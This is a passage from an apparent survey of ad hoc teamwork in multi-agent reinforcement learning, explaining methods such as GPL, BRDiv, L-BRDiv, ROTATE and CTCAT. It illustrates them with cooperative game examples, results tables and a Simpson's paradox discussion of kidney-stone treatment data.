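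For each teammate, GPL keeps a vector summarising its behaviour so far. It uses the vectors to predict what each teammate will do next and to estimate the value of every combination of actions:

Q(a) = Σ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

Here a lists everyone's actions, the first sum covers each agent j, and the second covers each pair of agents j and k. To choose its own action, the ego agent averages these values over what its teammates will probably do. If a teammate leaves, its terms drop out of the sums, and if one arrives, the same networks produce the new terms.

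Splitting the value like this also saves computation. Five agents with six actions each have 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations of actions. The formula needs only 5 × 6 individual values and 36 values for each of the ten pairs, or 390 in all. Adding a sixth agent raises the number of combinations to 46,656, but the number of values only to 576.

However, the formula cannot represent every task exactly. Suppose a box moves only if three robots all lift it. One or two robots lifting would achieve nothing, so every individual and pair value has to be zero. The formula would then give zero for three robots as well. It can still produce a useful approximation, and many tasks consist largely of actions by one or two agents.

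Rahman and colleagues tested GPL on foraging and two team games, with agents of different types entering and leaving. It earned significantly higher returns than the alternatives on most tasks and performed better with team sizes that were not used in training. They attribute this mainly to how the formula separates each teammate's contribution to the return. This version of GPL assumed that the ego agent could see the full state.

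The designer may also control several members of the team. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a warehouse where one company's robots have to work with another's. Training one good ad hoc agent and installing it in every robot the company owns can fail, as a small game shows.

Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Agents outside the designer's control choose 1 a third of the time. If the designer controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does, so training favours no particular policy. If the designer controls two agents and gives both the same policy, with each choosing independently, the highest probability of winning is still 4/9. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third agent chooses 0, which happens two-thirds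 of the time. Training one agent alone therefore does not teach two copies of it to take different roles.

The paper's method, POAM, combines an encoder like LIAM's with a single policy network for all the controlled agents. In simple movement tasks and the strategy game StarCraft II, POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the alternatives, and the encoder improved its results with unseen teammates. *Shapley Machine* (2025) applies ideas from game theory to the same problem.

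### Why an unknown partner is harder to respond to

Responding well to many partners is a harder task than responding well to one, so a single policy for all of them is not necessarily easier to find than a separate specialist for each, even though there is only one policy to train.

One difference is in the return it can achieve. No policy can earn more on average than a set of specialists would if each always met the right partner:

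max over q of Σ P(p) R(q, p) ≤ Σ P(p) max over q of R(q, p)

In the four-corner game with one round and four equally likely partners, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 9. Memory can narrow the gap over several rounds but not close it.

Finding the policy is also harder. Suppose there are ten states, and in each one the partner chooses between two actions with fixed probabilities. If the ego agent knows these probabilities, its best action depends only on the current state, so it has ten choices to make. If it does not know which of several partners it has, its best action may also depend on how often the partner has chosen each action in each state. After ten steps, there can be up to 20 million different sets of these counts. If the partner has a memory, the order of events matters too, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

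Zintgraf and colleagues call the policy that makes the best use of this information *Bayes-optimal*. It explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given how likely each partner is. They state that computing it exactly is intractable for all but the smallest tasks, so MeLIBA approximates it. Even so, a particular population may well have a simple response that works almost perfectly, such as copying the other driver's last choice of side on the narrow road.

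Trial and error can miss a good adaptive policy, even a simple one. In the previous section's game with a stubborn teammate and a copier, trying the second action twice and continuing only if the teammate follows averages 6.5 over ten rounds, against 5 for never experimenting. But a policy in training might learn to try the second action twice before it learns to use the result, and so always go back to the first. It would score 4 with the stubborn teammate and 4.5 with the copier, an average of 4.25. Playing the second action throughout averages 4.5. Both are worse than never experimenting, so a learner that improves in small steps may stop experimenting before it learns to respond to what the teammate does.

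In the coin game, a classifier could partly identify the recurrent policy's partner from the policy's memory, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The policy still scored well below MeLIBA, and Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that it had not learned to use the information in its memory.

### Policies that settle on one behaviour

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PADiff* that reinforcement learning itself encourages this failure. They say it tends to produce a policy with one dominant behaviour, even when several ways of cooperating would work, because it maximises a single average return. For example, a footballer who could shoot or pass to either of two teammates may learn only to shoot.

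Their alternative is a *diffusion policy*, which starts with a random action and refines it in several steps. Different random starts can lead to different actions in the same situation. The policy trains on recorded play and also learns to predict the team's future reward and a future state of the game, which should help it anticipate its teammates.

The researchers trained four separate populations of teammates. They used three to produce the recordings and kept the fourth, with 12 policies, for testing. PADiff scored higher than every method they compared it with, including LIAM and ODITS, in pursuit, foraging and Overcooked. The researchers reported an average gain of 35.25 per cent.

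This is good evidence that PADiff works with unseen partners, but weaker evidence that other methods do worse because they settle on one behaviour. Given the same situation many times, the trained policy took several different routes. But an agent needs the behaviour that suits its current partner, and variety alone can make things worse. If 60 per cent of drivers keep left, a driver who picks a side at random passes safely only half the time, while one who always keeps left passes safely 60 per cent of the time. Removing either of PADiff's two prediction tasks also lowered its returns substantially, so some of the gain probably comes from anticipating teammates. We can't tell from returns alone how much of the other methods' shortfall came from settling on one behaviour.

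### Adapting from a long record of play

A newer approach, *in-context reinforcement learning*, gives the network a much longer memory. Before choosing each action, the network reads a record of many past games. It is usually a transformer, the design behind large language models. Its weights do not change during play, so any improvement must come from what it reads.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested this in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game in which players see only a small area around them and the recipe keeps changing. The researchers recorded agents learning to play with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning, then used the records to train two kinds of transformer. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to imitate the whole course of learning, from clumsy early games to skilled later ones. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer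 (DPT) learns to predict the action an expert would take, given examples of play with the same teammate. AMAGO learned from the same records but was trained directly to maximise return.

The test partners came from four families of hand-written programs, which chose different actions from the training partners in most situations. The figures are average returns:

| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
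|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

On average, the trained agents were barely better than random in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones, but scores varied widely between families of partners. With the most capable family, even an agent acting at random scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens, because the partner could do the work alone. With the two least capable families, nearly every agent scored about zero in those kitchens.

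One kitchen also lowers the averages considerably. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, and in that kitchen AD scored −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random actions scored 0. Without that kitchen, the averages would rise to 11.3 for AD and 12.0 for DPT, compared with 8.9 for random actions. The agents had therefore learned something useful about cooking, but not enough to avoid losing points with an unfamiliar partner in a difficult kitchen.

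The agents did not adapt to their partners. Each test lasted 100 games with the same partner, yet the returns hardly changed between the first 20 games and the last 20. The researchers tried several remedies. Showing the agents what their partner had done raised AD's average from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones. Larger networks, a recurrent network and records of up to 10,000 steps did not produce clear improvement during play either. Scores were somewhat better with unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the training data, but the agents still adapted little.

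The benchmark did not include LIAM, ODITS or an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, so it does not show that every shared network would fail with these partners. The comparison with random actions also does not show how well a specialist could have scored with the least capable partners. An agent can adapt from a record of play in at least some conditions, since the agent in *CooT* kept improving over its first 15 games of ordinary Overcooked. In OvercookedV2, an agent has less information to adapt from because its partner is often out of sight.

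## Counting the responses that differ and choosing training partners, from 2022

A network that trains with many partners learns only the responses those partners require. Fictitious Co-Play left the choice of partners largely to chance. If a designer knew which responses a task requires, one training partner per response would be enough. From 2022, several groups tried to count those responses, or to find suitable partners without counting them.

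### When two partners need the same response

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, define two partner policies p and p′ as *strategically equivalent* when they have exactly the same set of best responses:

p ~ p′ if and only if BR(p) = BR(p′)

All the policies equivalent to p make up its *strategic equivalence class*. This class is the least an ego agent needs to know about its partner to identify every best response. Further detail about the partner cannot improve the agent's choice, and if partners from two classes are still possible, the agent cannot determine exactly which policies are optimal.

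Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, relabelled here:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the partner plays 2 less than half the time, the best response is X. If it plays 2 more than half the time, the best response is Y, and at exactly half, every policy does equally well. The infinitely many possible partners therefore fall into three classes. A partner who always plays 1 and one who always plays 3 never choose the same action, but they are in the same class because X is the best response to both.

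The number of classes can still be large. In one round of the ten-lever game where any match scores 1, a partner might pick at random from some group of levers. Any lever in that group is then a best response, so each of the 1,023 possible groups gives a different class. Lauffer and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that the number of classes can grow exponentially with the number of actions. To keep the number manageable in their experiments, they consider only partners who never act at random.

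### Why watching the partner helps

The researchers then computed the classes for several very small Overcooked kitchens. In one, called "Locked-in", two cooks stay in place and can only turn or use whatever is in front of them. They have seven steps to make a soup, and the onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two classes, which differ in who fetches which vegetable. Both cooks delay choosing a vegetable to see what the other does, but eventually one of them has to choose.

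In another version, the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other. This version has six classes, because the cooks must also agree in advance whether to add the tomato at step 4, 5 or 6.

Coordination Ring seems to need more agreement than either. The cooks walk around a central island and have 11 steps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. They can vary who brings which vegetable, which pot they use and which direction they walk. Yet the researchers found only one class, even with the stricter definition they used here, which puts two partners in the same *valued* class only if they have the same best responses and earn the same return with them.

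The narrow road shows how this is possible. Suppose one driver can see which side the other has taken before choosing. "Take the same side" is then a best response both to a partner who keeps left and to one who keeps right. When the cooks can see everything, Lauffer and colleagues count a response as best only if it is best in every situation that could arise, including those the partner in question would never cause. "Always keep left" works with the first partner but fails this test, so it does not put the two partners in different classes.

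An agent that can watch its partner therefore needs prior knowledge only when both must commit at the same time to plans that might clash. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this is rare in Overcooked, which would explain why agents can learn to cook fairly well with people without any human data. They expect prior knowledge to matter much more in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards.

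However, the result for Coordination Ring covers only competent partners, because the researchers counted policies in which each cook does as well as possible from every situation onwards, given what the other will do. This excludes the less skilled partners that proved essential in training Fictitious Co-Play. The ego agent also has to learn to watch its partner and adjust, but an agent trained by self-play may instead learn to always go round in the same direction, whatever its partner does.

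Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. It groups together the ways a partner might finish the game that have the same best response, then moves one step earlier and carries forward only one representative of each group. This saves a lot of computation. In Locked-in, an older method for finding best responses could not finish within its 30-minute limit on any game longer than two steps. But the new algorithm still has to go through the possible histories of play, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the game. The kitchen games lasted between 7 and 11 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that larger tasks will need approximations.

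### A set of responses that covers every partner

An agent needs to know only one best response to its partner. In the paper that introduced the four-corner task, Rahman and colleagues define a *coverage set* as a set of responses with at least one best response to every possible partner. A *minimum coverage set* is a coverage set from which no response can be removed without leaving some partner with no best response in the set.

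Such a set can contain far fewer responses than there are classes. The game with ten levers has 1,023 classes, but ten responses cover them all, one for each lever. The game with X and Y has three classes and needs two responses. The four-corner game needs four, because each corner is the only best response to the partner who always goes there.

The word "minimum" in "minimum coverage set" is slightly misleading, because a set from which nothing can be removed is not always the smallest. Suppose a driver can see which side the other driver is on before choosing, and the only possible partners are one who always keeps left and one who always keeps right. "Always keep left" and "always keep right" together form a minimum coverage set, since removing either leaves one partner uncovered. But "take the same side" covers both partners on its own, and an agent that uses it doesn't have to choose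 between two stored responses.

In principle, a designer could list all deterministic policies and keep each one that is the best response to some partner. But even a small task can have over a million such policies, so practical methods look for a fixed number of responses, K, and train a partner for each.

### Partners who do well only with their own match

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, BRDiv, in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*. They were responding to earlier methods that made partners' movements or actions as different as possible. But the same response suits two partners who take different routes to the same corner, so the ego agent learns little from training with the second.

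BRDiv trains K partners and K responses together. It pairs every partner with every response and arranges the returns in a table, where Cᵢⱼ is the return of partner i with response j. Training then tries to maximise

Σ Cᵢᵢ + α Σ [ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ) ]

where the second sum runs over all mismatched pairs, and α is a fixed weight, equal to 1 in the original paper. Each partner should do well with its own response and badly with the others. If two partners could share a response, a mismatched pair would score highly and lower the total. Researchers call this approach *adversarial diversity*.

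The researchers ran BRDiv for 16 million steps to produce four partners for a simple corner-reaching task, and for 200 million steps to produce six partners for foraging and eight for a cooking game. BRDiv also trains a best response to each partner, and the researchers gave these responses to a PLASTIC-Policy agent as its library. In the corner and foraging tasks, this agent did significantly better with unseen partners than agents whose training partners came from the older methods.

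In the cooking game, BRDiv did worse than its rivals when paired with hand-written partners, many of which could do only part of the job. Rahman and colleagues conclude that training with BRDiv's partners prepares an agent poorly for less capable ones. This is consistent with the Fictitious Co-Play result, since BRDiv rewards every partner for doing well with its match and so discourages clumsy ones.

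### When duplicates score higher than variety

BRDiv can also miss responses that capable partners need. In the four-corner game, a designer wants four partners, one for each corner. The returns of the matched pairs are then 10, 10, 8 and 8, a total of 36. But training could instead produce two partners who go to A and two who go to B, so that the matched pairs total 40. Rahman and colleagues' later paper compares the full BRDiv scores:

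| Partners | BRDiv score | Score when α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One for each corner | 36 + 120α | 156 |
| Two for A and two for B | 40 + 160α | 200 |

The duplicates score higher for every positive α, so adjusting the weight cannot solve the problem. Corners C and D score lower because their matched pairs earn only 8 and they still earn 6 when paired with A or B. BRDiv gives a higher score to pairs that earn 10 together and nothing when mismatched, even if some of them appear twice.

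The later method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed weight with conditions. It maximises the total return of the matched pairs, provided that for every i and every other j

R(qᵢ, pᵢ) ≥ R(qⱼ, pᵢ) + τ

R(qᵢ, pᵢ) ≥ R(qᵢ, pⱼ) + τ

where τ is a small margin. In other words, each partner must do better with its own response than with any other, and each response must do better with its own partner than with any other. Duplicates break both conditions because they do equally well with each other's responses. One partner for each corner satisfies them, since 10 and 8 are both above 6.

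Each condition has an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the policies break the condition, which pushes them harder to satisfy it, and falls towards zero once they do. The designer also doesn't have to search for a good α, which would take several complete training runs.

The second condition can exclude a response that some partners need, however. Here is an invented example:

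| | Skilled partner | Clumsy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Share the work | 10 | 5 |
| Do most of it alone | 8 | 6 |

Doing most of the work alone is the best response to the clumsy partner, so a coverage set must include it. But it earns 8 with the skilled partner and only 6 with the clumsy one, which breaks the condition. L-BRDiv could therefore leave it out, even though no other response works as well with the clumsy partner.

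### How much of the coverage set L-BRDiv found

Rahman and colleagues compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and a similar method called LIPO in four small tasks where they knew the coverage set:

| Task | Responses needed | L-BRDiv found | BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Corners with equal rewards | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | Fewer than 4 |
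| Foraging | 6 | 4 in one run, 5 in three | Fewer than L-BRDiv |

The six foraging responses are the six orders in which two agents can collect three objects. The researchers then trained an ego agent with each method's partners. L-BRDiv's agent earned significantly higher returns with unseen partners in every task except the one with equal rewards, where BRDiv's agent earned slightly more. L-BRDiv had found all four corners in that task too, but its partners sometimes wandered away from their corners, which made the ego agent less decisive.

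These results support training with one partner per response, but the tests suited the method because the researchers set K to exactly the number of responses each task needed. In a new task, a designer would not know that number, and setting K too low would guarantee that some responses were missing.

The test partners were also hand-written, and many corresponded directly to members of the coverage set. In foraging, six of the eight collected the objects in one of the six orders, while the other two went for the nearest or farthest object. In the corner tasks, some headed for a fixed corner and others chose a favourite corner 55 per cent of the time. The tests therefore show that an ego agent benefits from having practised the responses the researchers had in mind, but they reveal little about how it would do with partners who make unusual mistakes or adapt to it.

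Computation also limits how many partners the method can handle. It has to compare every partner with every response, so K partners make K² pairs. For each step of play, L-BRDiv makes 2K(K − 1) network evaluations to check its conditions, which is 60 for the six foraging responses but 28,560 for the 120 versions of a Hanabi colour convention. Graphics processors can do many of these in parallel, so they add little time when K is small. But L-BRDiv also picks its training pairs at random, so only one game in K matches a partner with its own response. With 120 partners, more than 99 per cent of the games would be between mismatched pairs.

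### Partners who sabotage strangers

Adversarial diversity rewards a partner for scoring badly with responses trained for other partners. The designer hopes this will produce a new convention, but the partner can earn the reward more easily by learning to recognise the response trained for it and sabotaging the game with any other, for example by deliberately playing unplayable cards in Hanabi. An ego agent learns little from such a partner, because almost everything it tries scores badly.

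Researchers disagree about whether to exclude these partners. Rahman and colleagues allowed them in most of their tasks, reasoning that a real teammate might behave that way. But in the matrix game, they hid the teammate's actions so that partners could not tell whom they were playing with.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, take the opposite view, because the ad hoc teamwork problem assumes that teammates are trying to do the task. They measure how badly an ego agent with policy q does with partner p by its *cooperative regret*:

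CR(q, p) = max over q′ of R(q′, p) − R(q, p)

Regret is the return of a best response minus the return the ego agent earns. In the four-corner game, an agent that always goes to A has a regret of 0 with the partner at A, 10 with the partner at B, and 2 with each of the others. The partner at B is therefore the most useful one to train with next.

Choosing partners by regret alone can still select poor ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a partner has two actions. The first earns the team 5 whatever the ego agent does, and the second earns 1 or 0, depending on the ego agent. The first action gives zero regret, so a program that maximises regret chooses the second, even though it earns the team less. Adding a second term to the objective, λ times the partner's return with its best response, solves this. The first action then scores 5λ and the second at most 1 + λ, so the program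 chooses the first whenever λ is above 0.25.

For longer games, they prove that a partner who maximises this combined objective earns at least

(λ × Rmax + Rmin) / (λ + 1)

with its best response. Rmax is the most that any partner could earn with its own best response, and Rmin is the least that any partner could earn with the current ego agent. If these are 10 and 0, a λ of 4 guarantees at least 8.

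But a partner can meet this standard and still sabotage strangers. It could cook normally as long as its teammate moves exactly as the best response to it would, and stop working permanently after any other move. It would then earn a high return with its best response and cause high regret with everyone else.

### Training with the partner that causes most regret

ROTATE prevents this by changing who the partner plays with in the middle of a game. The partner starts with the ego agent, and later the partner's best response takes the ego agent's place. ROTATE rewards the partner for what it and the best response can still achieve, which penalises a partner that has already wrecked the game. ROTATE also puts the ego agent into games that the best response began, which discourages the partner from using the opening moves to decide whether to cooperate.

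Training alternates between two stages:

1. With the ego agent frozen, ROTATE trains a new partner and its best response from scratch. The partner's objective combines the ego agent's regret with the partner's own competence, both measured from situations reached in either kind of game.
2. ROTATE adds this partner to a stored population and trains the ego agent with partners drawn from it at random, each equally likely.

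The designer does not have to know K or compare every pair, since each new partner plays only with its own best response and the current ego agent. However, regret may never reach zero. In the four-corner game with one round and an unknown partner, the lowest worst-case regret is 4, which the agent achieves by choosing between C and D at random. If the four partners are equally likely, always going to A lowers the average regret from 4 to 3.5 but raises the worst case to 10. ROTATE does not concentrate on the hardest partners in its population, partly because the ego agent might then spend its training on losses it cannot avoid.

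Wang and colleagues first tested whether swapping companions prevents sabotage. In a five-round game, two players could match on either of two actions for 1 point, or choose a third, which deducted a point and ended the game. When training maximised regret only from the start of the game, the last partner was almost certain to choose the third action in over a third of the 341 situations where it could. With ROTATE, that probability was close to zero in all 341. Adding a competence reward without the swaps helped less, leaving an average probability of 0.21 even at the highest weight tested.

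They then compared ROTATE with six other methods in foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, giving every method the same total amount of play. Two of the rivals need a brief introduction. CoMeDi, from 2023, is another form of adversarial diversity with a safeguard against sabotage, while Minimax Return creates whichever partner gives the ego agent the lowest return. The figures are the percentage of food collected in foraging and the average return in the kitchens, where a dish is worth 20 points:

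| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | BRDiv | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 100.3 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 175.0 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 44.8 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 36.3 |

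ROTATE came first in five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, so training with hostile partners does little harm. In foraging and Forced Coordination, where nobody can succeed alone, training with hostile partners gave the worst results.

ROTATE's tests were broader than L-BRDiv's, with 9 to 13 partners per task. Some partners came from self-play, some came from BRDiv, and others were hand-written. ROTATE also did well with a program that imitates people, and no rival did significantly better with it in any kitchen. But with the hardest partner in each kitchen, the ROTATE agent earned only 34 to 56 per cent of the estimated best-response return.

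The swaps' contribution to these scores is less clear. When the researchers removed the swaps but kept the competence reward, the gap to ROTATE was smaller than with regret alone in four of the six tasks. They conclude that a competence requirement at the start of the game was enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks. The stored population of old partners mattered more consistently, since removing it lowered scores in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

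The partners give a rough idea of how many responses a task needs. In Counter Circuit, the researchers identified seven conventions, such as passing onions across the counter or always walking clockwise. In foraging, ROTATE trained 30 partners, two of which did nothing. The other 28 averaged 0.499 out of a possible 0.5 with their own best responses and 0.427 with each other's. A response trained for one partner therefore scored about 86 per cent as much with another, so most of the 28 probably did not need a response of their own.

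ROTATE still needs a lot of compute because every round trains two new policies from scratch. Its estimates of regret can also be wrong, since they depend on how well the second policy has learned to respond. Wang and colleagues checked this for five partners in Counter Circuit by training separate responses for twice as long. The difference averaged 0.9 points but ranged from 29.1 points worse to 23.4 points better for individual partners. Errors that large could easily make ROTATE favour the wrong partner, since the largest regrets during training were between 25 and 50 points.

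### Relabelling partners instead of training more

When partners differ only in an arbitrary convention, a designer can avoid training most of them. Hammond and colleagues' symmetry-breaking augmentations relabel what the ego agent sees and reverse the relabelling on its actions. For example, mirroring the road makes a partner who keeps left appear to keep right. In Hanabi, the same method can make a single partner appear to use any of the 120 versions of its colour convention, with almost no extra computation.

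This works only for symmetries the designer knows about, and it cannot create a partner who differs in any other way. In the four-corner game, swapping the labels A and B leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a partner who goes to A can also serve as one who goes to B. Relabelling cannot turn that partner into one who goes to C, because a match there earns 8 instead of 10. The designer would still need two training partners to cover the four corners.

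Hammond and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi with two published groups of agents, known as SAD and IQL after their training algorithms. They trained ego agents with some members of a group and tested them with the rest. The figures are average scores out of 25:

| Training partners | SAD | SAD, relabelled | IQL | IQL, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| Six | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
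| All but two | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

Relabelling the colours helped in every case, but it did not replace training with different partners. One SAD partner with relabelled colours gave a score of 9.12, while six partners without relabelling gave 13.09, so the agents evidently differ in more than their colour conventions. With six partners, relabelling helped at least as much as adding the four or five others available.

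A designer can estimate the benefit before training by relabelling one of two partners and measuring how much their joint score changes. The change was large for SAD and IQL agents but small for agents trained with other-play, which already avoid conventions based on arbitrary labels. Relabelling other-play partners made no significant difference, with scores of 19.27 without it and 19.39 with it.

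Practising with relabelled partners also taught the ego agents to give fewer colour hints, because a partner with an unknown colour convention might misread them. As a result, they did significantly worse with one group of agents, which take colour hints literally and need to know the colour of about 65 per cent of the cards they play. Ego agents that had trained with SAD partners without relabelling gave more colour hints and scored higher with that group.

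## When partners of one type are wrongly treated alike

Well-chosen training partners don't guarantee that an agent will respond to them correctly. An agent that gives one response to every partner of a type can go wrong in three ways:

- *Bad grouping*: partners of the same type need different responses, as the partners at A and B did in the four-corner game.
- *Type confounding*: partners of the same type do share a best response, but the agent learns a different one.
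- *Unlisted partner*: the partner fits none of the types that the designer prepared for.

Each error lowers the return, but each needs a different repair. The designer has to split a bad grouping. After type confounding, the group can stay as it is and only the response has to change. With an unlisted partner, the agent may need a response it doesn't have.

A designer who can still play with the individual partners can tell the first two errors apart by trying every candidate response with each partner. If one response is best with all of them, the grouping is sound. Partners from the same strategic equivalence class always pass this test.

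### A treatment that is better for everyone and worse overall

Type confounding is the least obvious of the three, and Xing and colleagues illustrate it with a medical example. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, reported how well several treatments had removed kidney stones. Two of the treatments were open surgery and a keyhole operation, with 350 patients each. The table divides these patients by the size of their stones and gives the number treated successfully:

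| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had better results than keyhole surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but worse results overall. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, because it carries more risk of complications. As a result, 75 per cent of open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23 per cent of keyhole patients. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, so the overall figures mostly reflect which patients received each treatment. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

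For a fair comparison, we can give both treatments the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones and 49 per cent had large ones, so the adjusted success rates are

open surgery: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83%

keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% = 78%

The adjustment reverses the totals.

In ad hoc teamwork, the treatments correspond to the ego agent's responses and the patients to its partners. The type is "has kidney stones", and Xing and colleagues treat the two stone sizes as instances of it. An agent that remembered only the type, the response and the result would choose keyhole surgery, the worse option for both stone sizes, even if it had classified every patient correctly.

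Data on ten times as many patients would produce totals that were just as misleading if the same doctors allocated them in the same way. Xing and colleagues also distinguish this problem from *covariate shift*, where an agent meets a different mix of partners after training. In the patient example, the agent would choose wrongly even if the mix of patients never changed.

### Reweighting the results

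The success rate we want for a response is the one it would have if the agent used it with everyone of that type:

Σ P(success | response, instance) × P(instance | type)

The sum runs over the instances. The raw totals instead give

Σ P(success | response, instance) × P(instance | response, type)

The two differ only in how they weight the instances. Xing and colleagues' method, CTCAT, corrects the second by multiplying each result by

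weight = P(response | type) / P(response | type, instance)

By Bayes' theorem, this equals P(instance | type) / P(instance | response, type), the factor that turns the second sum into the first. The agent can estimate this factor by keeping running counts of how often it has used the response with the type as a whole and with this instance.

Half of the 700 patients had open surgery, but only 24 per cent of those with small stones did, so each open-surgery result for a small stone gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.24, or about 2.05. For large stones, the share was 77 per cent and the weight is about 0.65. After weighting, the 87 open-surgery patients with small stones count as about 178 and the 263 with large stones as about 172, and the success rate for open surgery becomes 83 per cent.

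In a simulation based on the table, with some random noise added, CTCAT estimated the success rates at 0.84 for open surgery and 0.79 for keyhole surgery. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each choice, estimated them at 0.77 and 0.83. It therefore favoured keyhole surgery, as did the four other algorithms tested.

Xing and colleagues' second example comes from a magazine publisher. The overall renewal rate rose from 51 per cent in January 1979 to 64 per cent in February, even though the January rate was higher in all five categories of subscriber. One category, people who had subscribed through a subscription service, rarely renewed, and its share of the total fell from 45 per cent in January to 9 per cent in February. CTCAT estimated the rates at 54 per cent for January and 50 per cent for February. A hand calculation that gives both months the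 same mix of subscribers produces almost the same figures, 54 and 49 per cent.

These two cases, which Xing and colleagues call "real-world scenarios", are re-analysed tables in which each choice leads to a single result. Neither includes anyone acting as a teammate, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that type confounding harms real teams.

The weights are also less reliable when an agent has rarely used a response with a particular instance. If it uses a response in half of its games with a type but in only 1 per cent of its games with one instance, each result from that instance gets a weight of 50. A few lucky games could then determine which response looks best. If the doctors had never used open surgery on small stones, weighting could not have made up for the missing results.

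### Why differences in skill make reversals possible

A reversal can happen only if the success rates of the two responses overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) states that if one treatment's worst rate in any subgroup is higher than the other's best, no mix of patients can reverse their order. With kidney stones, success rates differed by about 20 points between stone sizes but only about 5 between treatments, so the two treatments' rates overlapped considerably.

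Partners in a team can differ far more than that. Xing and colleagues tested CTCAT in a hunting game with two predators and four prey, each prey confined to its own small area of a grid. Both predators must surround a prey to catch it, and each has a private list of the prey it is willing to hunt. The ego agent chooses among four trained responses with different lists. The table shows how often each response succeeded with three teammates:

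| | Hunts 1, 2, 3 | Hunts 2, 3 | Hunts 2 | Hunts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate hunting 1, 4 | 40% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Teammate hunting 1, 2, 3 | 96% | 88% | 76% | 57% |
| Teammate hunting 1, 2, 4 | 73% | 39% | 64% | 1% |

The first response is best with all three teammates because they all hunt prey 1, and it is the only response that does too. But the second teammate does better with its worst response than the first teammate does with its best.

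Suppose an agent plays nine out of ten of its games using the first response with the first teammate, and the rest with the second teammate. For the second response, these proportions are reversed. The first response then succeeds in 46 per cent of games and the second in 80 per cent. The agent would choose the second response, although it is worse than the first with both teammates.

### What the hunting experiment found

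Xing and colleagues treated the three teammates as one type, using the first two to describe the type and keeping the third as the unknown teammate for evaluation. For training, they stored 10,000 interactions and controlled how often each teammate appeared with each response. One dataset paired teammates and responses evenly, and each of the other three made a different inferior response look best.

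The baselines for CTCAT were LIAM, MeLIBA, ODITS and FIAM, a version of LIAM that also receives the teammate's private observations. Changing the frequencies changed which response the baselines preferred, while CTCAT's choices stayed consistent. It also skewed the choices of a version of CTCAT without the weights, which is good evidence that the weights made the difference.

The researchers then tested whether watching the teammate for longer would help. The agent stood still for 5, 10 or 15 steps before choosing, using training data that favoured the second response. Longer observation raised the share of correct choices by about 10 percentage points for most baselines, but they remained about 40 points behind CTCAT. A well-trained pair finishes this game in about 16 steps on average, so an agent that watches for 15 has used nearly all the time it would normally need to win.

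These results show that skewed training data can mislead several kinds of network. The researchers skewed the data deliberately, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary training produces such data. CTCAT also had an advantage because its weights depend on knowing which teammate took part in each stored game, which the other methods are not designed to use.

### When ordinary training avoids the bias

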